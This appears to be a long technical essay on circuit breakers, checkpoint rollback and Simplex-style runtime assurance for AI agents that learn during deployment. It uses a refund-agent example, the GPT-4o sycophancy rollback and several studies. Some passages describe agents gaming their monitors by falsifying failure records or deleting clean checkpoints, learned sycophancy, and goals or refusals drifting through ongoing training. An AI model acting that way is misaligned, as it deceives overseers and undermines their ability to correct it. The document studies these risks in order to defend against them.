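The shop could hold every refund for six hours before paying it. A refund approved at 10:20 would then still be pending at 15:40, and staff could review all 110 before any money left the shop. This delay is reasonable for refunds, which customers expect to take a few days, but it wouldn't work for an agent that answers questions in a live chat. If a weak failure signal takes five days on average to trip the breaker, a six-hour delay will catch only the most recent refunds.

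If an action has to happen immediately, the system can instead make up for it later with a second action, called a compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* borrows this approach from the saga pattern in database design, which divides a long transaction into short steps and pairs each with a step that undoes it. To roll back, the system runs the matching undo steps. If the refund agent has marked an order as returned, paid the customer and sent a confirmation, the shop would send a correction, ask for the money back and restore the order's status.

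The design sorts actions by whether a later action can undo them fully, partly or not at all, and it requires explicit permission for those that can't be undone. Changing an order's status is easy to reverse. A refund is partly reversible, since the customer may have closed the account or may refuse to return the money. An email can't be unsent, and the customer may have acted on it before a correction arrives.

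Before an agent commits to an action, the design saves a checkpoint, the details of the call and an idempotency token. The token is an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore a repeated request. If the restored agent has no memory of paying a refund and tries again with the same token, the payment service ignores the second request, which prevents the double payment described earlier.

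Compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once. Suppose the refund agent marks an item as returned, and a stock agent then sells it to someone else. Undoing the return would leave the shop's records wrong. Randell described a related problem, the domino effect, in which restoring one process means also restoring every process that has received information from it, directly or through other processes. If a fraud-detection model has trained on the refund agent's decisions since 10:20, it needs a rollback too.

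The architecture's developers admit that the gap between their design and current software is largest here. They have built and tested only the part that makes decisions, so there is no evidence yet about how often the design's compensations would succeed. The design also doesn't settle who should carry out the compensations for a learning agent. The agent that made the mistakes is a poor choice, even after a restore, and a fixed program or a person would be safer.

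### How often rollback works on a simulated robot arm

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few measurements of rollback itself. Its agent controls a simulated robot arm with separate skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each new version of a skill must pass several checks and trials before it takes control. A monitor then tracks its success rate, anomalies and rule violations. If these cross set limits, the system can restore the previous version.

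To test this, the researchers put upgraded skills into use and then disturbed the arm by adding sensor noise, changing the objects' positions, delaying the arm's movements, or doing all three at once. They made 12 attempts with each kind of disturbance in each of five runs, 240 in total. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of them, or about 191 (the paper's abstract gives 79.8%). The rates for the four kinds of disturbance ranged from 78.3% to 81.7%, a difference too small to rank them.

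A rollback counted as successful only if it returned the arm to a safe, working state; loading the old version without an error was not enough. One rollback in five failed this test. The most likely reason is that the disturbances affected the arm and its surroundings, so the restored version was subject to the same noise and delays as the one it replaced. If so, many of the failures have the same cause as the problems with old versions described above.

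An upgrade can also break the rollback. In the researchers' example, a new grasping skill succeeds more often but squeezes 40% harder and skips a check of the arm's alignment. Each grasp stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so the arm can no longer recover properly when something goes wrong.

Qin and colleagues therefore test before each upgrade whether the old version can still load, the fallback still works and the monitor still recognises known failures. They estimate that without this test, the success rate of rollback would fall from 79.6% to 58.3%. They calculated this from records of the complete system instead of running an experiment without the test, so it is less reliable than the main result.

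The experiment used a simulation, deliberate disturbances and skills that changed in distinct versions. A refund agent has no sensors or motors, and its rollbacks may succeed more or less often. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a rollback has worked. An operator needs a plan for when it hasn't, such as keeping the agent suspended.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI carried out the most prominent rollback of a language model so far, withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

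User feedback was part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Many of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

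Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of its behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results from users and later called this the wrong decision.

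The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

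A failure-count breaker would probably not have helped. The model was working normally, and the feedback such a breaker might have counted had improved, at least among trial users. A weight-drift check would have detected that the weights had changed, but OpenAI had changed them on purpose. People noticed the problem by reading what the model wrote.

The prompt change is a useful step between doing nothing and a full restore. It took effect sooner than the rollback and didn't change the weights. While looking for a clean checkpoint, the shop could similarly tell a language-model refund agent to send all large refunds to staff. But an agent that has learned a habit may not follow such an instruction reliably, so a prompt change can't replace the rollback.

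To keep the fault from coming back, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. The rollback could not undo the advice the model had already given. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, but OpenAI didn't say in its posts how many of them had acted on bad advice.

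This was a periodic update, not online learning. OpenAI trained, tested and released the new version, and its weights then stayed the same until the rollback. GPT-4o had received five such major updates in about a year. Choosing a checkpoint was simple because there was one previous version and millions of people had already used it. An agent that updates every hour would have produced about 100 more versions between the start of the rollout and the start of the rollback, each trained on feedback from the sycophantic versions before it and used for no more than an hour.

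## Running the breaker and the rollback together

A breaker suspends a faulty agent, but without a rollback the same faulty agent later returns to work. If there is only a rollback, the agent keeps working while someone looks for a clean copy. Using both solves both problems, but only if the steps happen in the right order.

### The joint procedure

```
when the breaker trips or the drift alarm goes off:
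    send new requests to the fallback
    hold every action that has not yet taken effect
    stop learning, and stop deleting old checkpoints
    save a copy of the agent's current state
    record the incident

    look for the cause
    if it is unknown, or this is the second incident in 3 days:
        call a person and stay suspended

    if the fault is outside the agent:
        wait for the repair and keep the current version
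    else:
        correct the reward or remove the bad data
        restore the newest clean checkpoint that passes today's tests
        if there is none: call a person and stay suspended

    run the chosen version on recorded cases
    allow trial actions with learning still off
    if either goes badly: call a person and stay suspended

    resume work, then turn learning back on
```

The fraudulent claims began at 10:20 and set off the alarm at 15:40. Suppose the shop holds every refund for six hours and keeps the latest seven hourly checkpoints.

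| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 15:40 | Trip | New requests go to staff, and about 110 refunds approved since 10:20 stay on hold |
| 15:41 | Freeze | Learning stops, and the system copies the faulty weights, notes and replay buffer |
| 15:45 | Diagnose | Staff rerun the day's requests on the current version and on older copies, without paying anyone |
| 16:15 | Restore | The system loads the 10:00 copy and removes the fraudulent records from the training data |
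| 16:30 | Test | The restored agent decides 50 recorded requests with known answers |
| 16:45 | Trial | The agent handles the next 20 requests, and staff approve each refund |
| 17:15 | Resume | The agent works alone again, and learning restarts once staff have blocked the fraudulent claims |

The system has to extend the hold on the 110 refunds as well as stop new actions, because the earliest refund would otherwise go out at 16:20, in the middle of the repair. If learning continued, the 16:00 update would train on about 28 more requests from the bad period. The hourly saves would also keep replacing old copies, and the 17:00 save would delete the clean copy from 10:00.

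AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends capturing an agent's state for investigators before isolating it. That order makes sense if isolation would destroy the evidence. But the refund agent's breaker only redirects requests and leaves the program in memory, so the shop can suspend the agent first and copy its state a minute later.

Rerunning the same requests on two versions is an easy way to narrow down the cause. If the 10:00 copy decides them correctly and the current version doesn't, the fault is probably in what the agent has learned since. If both make the same mistakes, the cause is more likely a broken tool, a changed rule or a kind of request that neither version can handle.

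The 10:00 copy was also in service when the attack began, so it probably granted the first fraudulent claims and would grant them again without a filter.

The pass mark for the test on recorded cases has to allow for normal errors. An agent with the usual error rate of 2% gets all 50 cases right only 36% of the time. If the shop allows up to four errors, that agent passes more than 99% of the time, but an agent that fails on 20% of requests passes only about 2% of the time.

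Learning stays off during the trial because an agent that changes midway is no longer the one that passed the test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires this in its own trial stage and treats any version that changes during the trial as a new candidate, unless a separately justified procedure covers the learning.

### Failure counts and rollback loops

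A rollback should reset the count of consecutive failures, since those failures belong to a version that is no longer running. It should not reset a cumulative failure budget or the record of incidents. If each rollback renewed a budget of 31 failures, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on 20% of them could use up six budgets a day, with about 200 failures and no overall limit.

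A rollback should not reset the statistical error budget. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* numbers every test of a proposed update and gives later tests a smaller share of the allowed error. The numbering continues after a rollback. With a total allowance of 5%, restarting after each of 15 rollbacks could raise the chance of accepting at least one harmful update to about 54%, if the periods were independent.

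The one-parameter refund agent would set off its drift alarm every 11 hours, so fifteen rollbacks in a week is realistic. A rule that calls a person only after two incidents in six hours would never take effect. The period has to be longer than the fault takes to return, so the procedure above uses three days. A healthy agent trips the three-in-a-row breaker about once every four months, so two false alarms from it within three days would be very rare.

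A different loop starts when the agent's environment has changed. Suppose the shop introduces a stricter returns policy at noon and the agent's error rate jumps. The system restores yesterday's version, which also follows the old policy and fails just as often, so the system rolls back further. Older versions may fit the new policy even less well. Testing each checkpoint on current cases stops this loop before an old version reaches customers.

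The shop can also break either loop by leaving learning off after a restore. A frozen agent at θ = 0 keeps granting half of all requests. That rate may not be ideal, but it won't rise. This gives staff days rather than hours to correct the reward, and customers still get quick answers.

If a program finds that no checkpoint passes, a person has to decide whether the reward is wrong or whether the test misreads the returns policy. That person also needs explicit authority to keep the agent suspended, and the fallback needs enough staff. Handling 42 requests an hour at five minutes each takes four people. A shop with only one available would soon be under pressure to restart the agent before anyone had found the fault.

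### Keeping the monitor out of the learner's reach

An agent can learn to lower its failure count without failing less, and access to the monitor's records would make this easier. A refund agent with write access to the payment log could learn to mark failed payments as "resolved". An agent with broad file access could delete the clean checkpoints while clearing space on a full disk.

The shop therefore has to prevent the agent's tools from changing the counter, its thresholds, the test cases or the checkpoints, and prevent the training program from adjusting them to improve the reward. The training program needs permission to write new checkpoints, but a separate program should control deletion.

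*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* applies this separation to agents that write their own rules. The agent can propose a rule, but its tools can't edit the evaluator, the test cases, the record of accepted rules or the program that decides which rules to keep. The design assumes that the agent isn't trying to get around these limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, instead tells operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

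A monitor can also stop working, and a breaker that receives no reports would then count no failures, just as if the agent were working perfectly. It is safer to have the monitor send a signal every minute and the breaker open if several signals are missing, although this causes some unnecessary suspensions.

### SOL, an early system with measured results

Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested a similar combination of safeguards in *SOL*, a framework for small learning programs that manage servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure's servers ran 77 kinds of management agent alongside customers' programs, and the researchers judged that 35% of these kinds of agent could benefit from learning on the server itself. A model that does this learns from whatever the customer runs, so nobody can test it fully in advance.

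SOL splits each agent into two loops that run separately. The model loop learns and predicts, and the actuator loop changes the server's settings.

1. The model loop collects measurements and discards any that fail a validity check, such as a processor speed outside the possible range.
2. Once it has enough valid data, it updates the model and makes a prediction with an expiry time.
3. At regular intervals, it assesses the model. While the model fails this assessment, SOL withholds its predictions and passes on cautious default ones.
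4. The actuator loop acts on the latest prediction. If none arrives in time, it takes a safe action without one.
5. A separate check measures the agent's effect on customers or on the server, whatever the state of the model. If the effect is bad, SOL undoes the agent's changes and halts the actuator until the problem has passed.

Operators can also run a clean-up function at any time to stop the agent and restore the server's settings, even if the agent has crashed. They don't need to know how the agent works to use it.

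The researchers built three agents and then caused failures on purpose. SmartOverclock uses Q-learning to decide every second whether a customer's program would benefit from a faster processor, which uses more power. SmartHarvest predicts how many processor cores customers will need in the next 25 milliseconds and lends out the rest. SmartMemory learns how often to scan each region of memory so it can move rarely used data to slower, cheaper memory.

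| Agent and failure | Without the relevant safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock: 5% of readings invalid | performance 17% lower | no loss |
| SmartOverclock: model always picks the top speed | power up 268% | power up 18% |
| SmartOverclock: predictions 30 seconds late | power up 36% | power up 3% |
| SmartHarvest: misleading data from fully busy periods | response times up to 40% longer | well under 10% longer |
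| SmartHarvest: predictions 1 second late | response times up to 30% longer | effect up to three times smaller |
| SmartMemory: workload that keeps changing | memory target met 66% of the time | met 90% of the time |

The 268% figure comes from a disk-limited program, which gains nothing from a faster processor. SmartOverclock compares the rewards from the last ten seconds of overclocking with the rewards expected at normal speed. If the overclocking rewards are lower by a set margin, SOL returns the processor to normal speed. Some of the remaining 18% probably comes from exploration, because the agent keeps trying random speeds 10% of the time.

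The same broken model did no harm on a storage program that always benefits from a faster processor. A check on results can't find a fault like this until the workload changes.

SmartMemory shows why SOL checks both the model and its effects. With only the effects check, the agent recovered immediately from brief problems but took several minutes to recover when the model stayed inaccurate for longer. Checking the model avoided that longer episode altogether. The two checks complement each other much as a drift check and a breaker do, except that SOL's model check measures how well the model predicts rather than how far its weights have moved.

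These are large improvements, and few other studies have measured safeguards on agents that learn during use. But the researchers ran everything on one server and deliberately caused the kinds of failure the safeguards were designed for. They did not test what happens when the reward is wrong, though they admit that SmartOverclock uses an imperfect measure of whether a program benefits, the number of instructions its processor completes per second.

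### Learning on or rolling back

While SOL withholds a model's predictions, the model keeps learning from new data. SOL uses it again once it passes the assessment, without restoring old weights. The joint procedure instead stops learning and goes back to an earlier copy of the model.

Continued learning works for SOL's agents because a server produces fresh measurements whether or not anyone uses the model's predictions, and the right answer is usually known within seconds. SmartOverclock gets 3,600 chances an hour to correct itself, and the refund agent gets one. SOL also checks the data before the model learns from them. Its agents' mistakes are easy to reverse, since a processor can slow down again and a borrowed core can go back to its owner.

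A suspended refund agent gets no thumbs-up for decisions it doesn't carry out. It could still learn by comparing its own decision on each request with that of the staff who replace it. About 42 good examples an hour might correct a small fault in time. If the agent instead kept training with its old reward and the old records in its buffer, it would become more generous with refunds while suspended.

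Rollback is better when the data or the reward were bad, because it removes their effect in one step, but if the world has changed, every old checkpoint is out of date and the agent should keep learning. At 15:41, the shop may not know which has happened. It could put the restored copy into service while a second copy learns from staff decisions without acting, then compare the two on the same requests. This takes little extra compute for a small adapter, and it gives the shop a replacement if the restored copy is out of date.

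### Checking updates before they take effect

An operator who rejects harmful updates at the start will need fewer rollbacks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* and *Self-Healing Harness* both take this approach, and they reveal different weaknesses.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption* deals with an evaluator that is too optimistic, such as a judge model that prefers the new version's style. It scores one sample of tasks with the everyday evaluator. On a separate sample, it compares that evaluator with a more trustworthy procedure, such as human review, to estimate how much it exaggerates the gain. The update passes only if

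measured gain − sampling margin − upper estimate of the exaggeration ≥ required gain

It must also not have lost too much on a list of protected abilities, compared with a fixed reference version.

The paper tests this in a simulation with no real agent. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten proposed updates, and each update was equally likely to be helpful (a true gain of 0.25) or harmful (a loss of 0.10). The required gain was 0.05. When the evaluator overstated gains by 0.25, a harmful update appeared to gain 0.15 and passed a naive gate that used the evaluator's scores uncorrected. That gate let through at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. With the correction for overstatement, no harmful updates got through in any campaign.

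If each update has a one-in-two chance of being harmful, the chance that ten updates include at least one harmful one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, which is about 2,997 campaigns in 3,000. The naive gate therefore failed in nearly every campaign that contained a harmful update. When the evaluator overestimated by only 0.10, harmful updates appeared to bring no improvement, and the naive gate let none of them through.

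The correction also depends on a representative sample. In another test, the evaluator overestimated by 0.25 on the real tasks but by only 0.05 on the sample used to check it, and the stricter gate accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. This could easily happen to the refund agent if the shop checked its judge on ordinary requests and the judge's scores were most inflated on fraudulent ones.

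Even a representative sample may take too long to collect. The stricter gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the helpful updates with 5,000 tasks in each sample, but all of them with 20,000. Under the paper's conservative formula, being confident of accepting an update that beats the requirement by 0.10 takes 84,564 observations per measure for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth. For the refund agent, the first decision would take 85 days. The gate might suit a model that changes a few times a year, but it can't approve hourly updates.

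*Self-Healing Harness* controls which written rules an agent keeps and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the agent's scores stall or fall, the system looks at what went wrong and writes a rule to prevent it. It then replays up to three earlier failures and two protected cases, where the agent had done well on at least some measures. It keeps the rule if one of the failures improves by at least 0.05 on the relevant score and no score in any replayed case drops by 0.05 or more.

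In 16 runs across three benchmarks, replay led the system to reject 383 rules. Of these, 211 had fixed the failure they were written for but damaged a protected case. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. The system probably missed other harmful side effects, since it checked so few protected cases. Weight updates may well cause the same kind of damage, and it would be harder to trace. An operator can also remove one bad rule and keep the rest, which a rollback of the weights doesn't allow.

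Agents with the harness scored higher than those without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The study didn't include agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the gate. Agents with the harness cost 1.72 times as much in total as those without it, and tasks took them roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

Checking each change also failed to prevent a gradual decline. In one run, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent went from scoring slightly better than the plain version (+0.017) to slightly worse (−0.016). Every rule had passed its own test. A second check replayed old failures with all the rules active, but it flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it missed this smaller loss spread over many tasks. A moving drift reference can also miss a gradual decline.

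### A library with the necessary parts

Existing software provides much of this machinery, but operators may have to connect the parts themselves. pkg.go.dev's *online* (2026) documents a Go library for online learning with "drift detection and model rollback". The library can save numbered copies of a model's weights, restore any of them, and undo the latest adapter update until the operator confirms it. It can also reject an update if the model's loss rises too much or the weights in any layer become too large.

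The library measures drift by performance, and its alarms start retraining or a search for a better model design. The documentation doesn't describe an automatic link between drift and rollback. One alarm tracks daily profits and losses and goes off when the current risk-adjusted result falls more than one standard deviation below its past average. If those results followed a bell curve, a healthy model would set it off about 16% of the time, so triggering a rollback from this alarm would probably discard a lot of useful learning.

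The saved copies contain only weights, so a restored model would lack its optimiser state and replay data. The library also deletes the oldest copy once it has saved a set number, and that copy could be the only clean one. Its developers label it an alpha version, and the latest release of the larger package no longer includes it. The library is a reasonable starting point for an experiment, but an operator would still have to write most of the joint procedure.

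### What official texts ask for

The EU AI Act covers both stopping an AI system and controlling what it learns, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. An automatic breaker alone wouldn't meet this requirement, because a person must be able to trip it too. The requirement for a safe state also implies that developers need to consider what the system falls back to.

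Under Article 15, developers of systems that keep learning after release must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against such feedback loops. The refund agent learns from the customers it has just pleased, which is a loop of this general kind. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but it doesn't require checkpoints or set a limit on drift.

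Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. An ordinary refund agent probably falls into neither group.

The guide by NIST, NSA and CISA is more detailed but voluntary. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, though they say it may also help those who deploy such agents. It defines a control incident as significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits, such as an unauthorised payment. Actions that an attacker induces don't count as the primary cause of such an incident. By this definition, the afternoon of fraudulent claims would be an ordinary security problem, while an agent learning by itself to break the refund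 policy could be a control incident. The shop's first steps would be the same in both cases.

The guide recommends that, before any incident, operators write down how they will respond to particular situations, automate enforcement, and build a fast way to block or end an agent's activity. They should also set criteria for incident severity and practise their response.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the later steps include a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, and saving the model's weights for the investigation. Before restarting an agent, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. The joint procedure above tests the agent before it resumes but doesn't test the breaker. The shop could test the breaker by sending three fake payment errors through it and checking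 that it trips.

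## What the two safeguards guarantee

Some guarantees are modest but easy to prove. They hold for any agent, whatever it has learned, because they follow from how the breaker and the rollback work.

### Guarantees that need no knowledge of the agent

Suppose a cumulative budget allows N counted failures, and the agent can have at most m actions in progress at once. The breaker lets an action start only while the count is below N. Once the count reaches N, no new action starts, so any later failure must come from one of the m − 1 other actions already in progress. The total number of counted failures is therefore at most

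N + m − 1

The refund agent handles one request at a time, so a budget of 31 allows at most 31 counted failures. If each is a wrong refund and the shop caps refunds at $200, they can cost at most $6,200.

The proof assumes that the count survives restarts, that the agent can't change it, and that the breaker stays open until a person renews the budget. In the proof, an action is in progress until its outcome reaches the counter. If the shop learns of a wrong refund only from a fraud report three days later, m is about 3,000 instead of 1, and the same budget permits up to 3,030 failures.

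A rule based on consecutive failures has no such limit, because an agent that keeps failing twice and then succeeding once never reaches a threshold of three. If failures are independent, the breaker will eventually trip, but there is no limit on how long that can take. After it trips, a successful trial returns the agent to work with its failure count reset to zero.

An exact restore brings back the old parameters, but it guarantees the old behaviour only if the agent's inputs, memory and tools are also the same. Even then, an agent that uses random numbers may give a different output, although each possible output is as likely as before.

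A drift check that runs before each update guarantees that every deployed version is within the chosen distance of the reference, but weight distance is a poor predictor of behaviour.

### Five hundred copies of one agent

If a large retailer runs 500 copies of the refund agent, each with its own budget of 3 counted failures, together they can produce 1,500 before the last copy stops. This could easily happen if all the copies load the same faulty update.

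A shared counter lowers the limit, but by how much depends on when it checks the budget.

| Arrangement | Most counted failures |
|---|---|
| 500 separate budgets of 3 | 1,500 |
| One shared budget of 3, which blocks new actions once it runs out | 502 |
| One shared budget of 3, with a token for every action | 3 |

With a simple shared budget, the other 499 copies could all be partway through an action when the third failure arrives, though only about 29 copies are busy at any moment if each request takes five seconds. With tokens, a copy must take one of three tokens before it starts an action, and it returns the token only if the action succeeds. This limits the total number of failures to three, but it also means that no more than three copies can work at once.

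A shared budget of 3 failures is also too small for normal work. At 500,000 requests a day and the normal error rate of 2%, the copies would use it up in about 26 seconds. A shared CUSUM alarm works better because it responds to an unusual failure rate. With a threshold of 18, the average time between false alarms across all the copies is at least four months. If a bad update makes every copy fail on 20% of its actions, the alarm goes off after about 60 actions and 12 failures, or roughly ten seconds. If each copy had its own CUSUM with the earlier threshold of 11.8, the copies would fail about 4,000 times before they had all stopped.

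The retailer still needs a separate counter for each copy, because a fault in one would barely change the overall failure rate. It also has to check whether the software that manages the copies replaces each suspended copy with a new one whose count starts at zero. If it does, there is no limit on total failures.

### Five premises behind containment

The argument that a breaker and rollback together can contain a misbehaving agent needs five premises:

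1. Harm produces failures that the breaker counts.
2. The first few failures are tolerable.
3. The fault lies in the learned parameters.
4. A clean checkpoint exists.
5. Suspending the agent is itself safe.

If all five are true, the breaker stops the agent after a tolerable amount of harm, and the rollback removes the cause.

No matter how small its failure budget, the breaker cannot contain an agent whose misbehaviour isn't counted as failure. The best remedy is to have staff check a random sample of the agent's actions. If they check one refund in ten and the breaker has a budget of 3, it trips after 30 wrong refunds on average and has a 99% chance of tripping by the 81st. This assumes that staff can recognise a wrong refund and report it at once, and that the agent can't tell which refunds they will check.

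For some actions, even one failure is too many. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. A patient may press the button too often, and an overdose can be fatal, so the pump has to be safe even when the patient's actions aren't. A breaker that waited for the first overdose would act too late, so something has to check potentially fatal actions beforehand. For smaller harms, the operator can limit the size of each action, as the $200 refund cap does, so that the worst total is acceptable.

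The third premise, that the fault lies in the learned parameters, is false if the fault comes from the reward, a tool or the agent's notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning after release could change a language-model agent's goals, and that some of these changes could spread through memory. Before release, a company can choose training tasks that don't reward bad behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward bad behaviour. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. An agent might also reflect on its goals, perhaps because two of them conflict, and save its conclusion in memory. If several copies share that memory, they could all adopt the conclusion.

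The same learning could undo earlier safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that safety training and abilities share the same weights, with no barrier between them. In its example, a coding assistant learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it gradually refuses less. Lawfare warns that behaviours a developer has removed could return through training during use. These are mostly arguments rather than experimental results. Shao and colleagues' finding that self-training weakened refusals supports the claim about safety training, but there is much less evidence that agents revise their goals through reflection.

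Rollback has the advantage of not requiring anyone to identify the new goal. If the operator restores every copy's weights and memory to the release version and keeps learning off, anything the agents acquired since release is gone. This doesn't help if the fault was already there at release. The Oxford post also proposes keeping a learning model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it if it drifts too far, though it says that no such proposal is fully developed.

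A clean checkpoint may not exist if the fault began before the oldest saved copy, and a slow change in goals could take months to notice. Testing may not show which old copies are clean. The LessWrong post notes that an agent's behaviour can depend on months of accumulated memories, which testers can't easily reproduce, and that frequent testing during use would be expensive. The shop can make it much more likely that a clean copy exists by saving a thoroughly tested copy every month, in addition to the release copy it already keeps. If none of these copies passes the current tests, the agent has to stay suspended, and the outcome then depends on whether suspension is safe.

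### When an agent can't simply stop

When a breaker cuts off the refund agent, customers can wait for staff, but when it cuts off the driving program in a moving car, something else has to steer and brake immediately until the car stops. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 108 km/h (30 metres per second), braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 75 metres.

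An open trading position can lose money while the agent does nothing. Suppose a trading agent borrows 10,000 shares, sells them at $50 each, and has to buy them back later. If a breaker suspends the agent and the price rises to $55, the firm is $50,000 worse off. Buying all the shares back immediately may not be safe either, because such a large order could push the price up further.

In other cases stopping is harmless but comes too late. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) studies an artificial pancreas, a device that automatically gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the device can only turn off the pump, not counteract an excessive dose it has already given.

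The breaker should hand control to a backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In a self-driving car, the backup might be a simple program that keeps the car in its lane and brakes. But the handover has to happen while the car still has room to stop.

### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance hands control to a backup before the system can leave the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

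The system has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. Let s be the current state, f(s, a) the state that follows action a, U the set of unsafe states, and β(s) the action the backup would take. The recoverable set R has two properties:

- R contains no state in U.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

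Before each step, the monitor predicts the next state under the complex controller's action. If that state is in R, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup acts. Either way, a system that starts the step in R also ends it in R. By repeating this argument for every step, engineers can prove that a system that starts in R never reaches an unsafe state.

Phan and colleagues apply this to a small simulated rover. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop. They add a safety distance of 0.2 metres, plus 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between the sensors. At top speed, the rover is therefore in a recoverable state only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The monitor checks where the rover would be a tenth of a second later, and the backup brakes if that would be too close to an obstacle, whereas a breaker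 with a budget of 3 would allow three collisions.

A breaker acts only after harm has happened, so it always allows some, but it needs no model of how the harm occurs. Simplex can prevent all harm, but only if engineers can define the harm as a set of states and predict it at least one step ahead. Sha points out that a control command is safe to carry out if the system stays within the backup's limits afterwards, so the monitor can check for that instead of judging whether the command is correct, which may be impossible. In his practical example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older Boeing 747, can handle.

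The proof holds only if the monitor reads the current state and predicts the next one correctly. If exact prediction is impossible, a common solution is to shrink R by the furthest the system could move in one step, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). Sha adds that the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the backup, and that the backup must run on time and work despite the faults the engineers planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

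The shop can apply the same principle to refunds. Suppose it lets the agent pay out up to $5,000 a day. Before each payment, a fixed program adds the amount to the day's total and sends the request to staff if the sum would exceed $5,000. The agent can never pay out more than this in a day, however much its parameters have changed, even if nobody notices a failure. But all $5,000 could still go to fraudsters, because the program can't identify fraudulent claims.

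Verifying a backup in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft provably avoid collisions even though the neural networks that control them sometimes give unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that such a system can always return to the last safe path it computed, so the safety proof doesn't depend on the backup being right every time.

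*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends Simplex for systems that learn, because tests and proofs before release can't guarantee that a system will only behave in ways its designers anticipated. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies Simplex to a vehicle, with several backup controllers instead of one. Each can recover from different states, so the unverified controller can operate in more of them. The calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, out of the 50 available at each step. An operator needs to know the worst case, because the proof fails if the backup acts too late.

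### Retraining while the backup is in control

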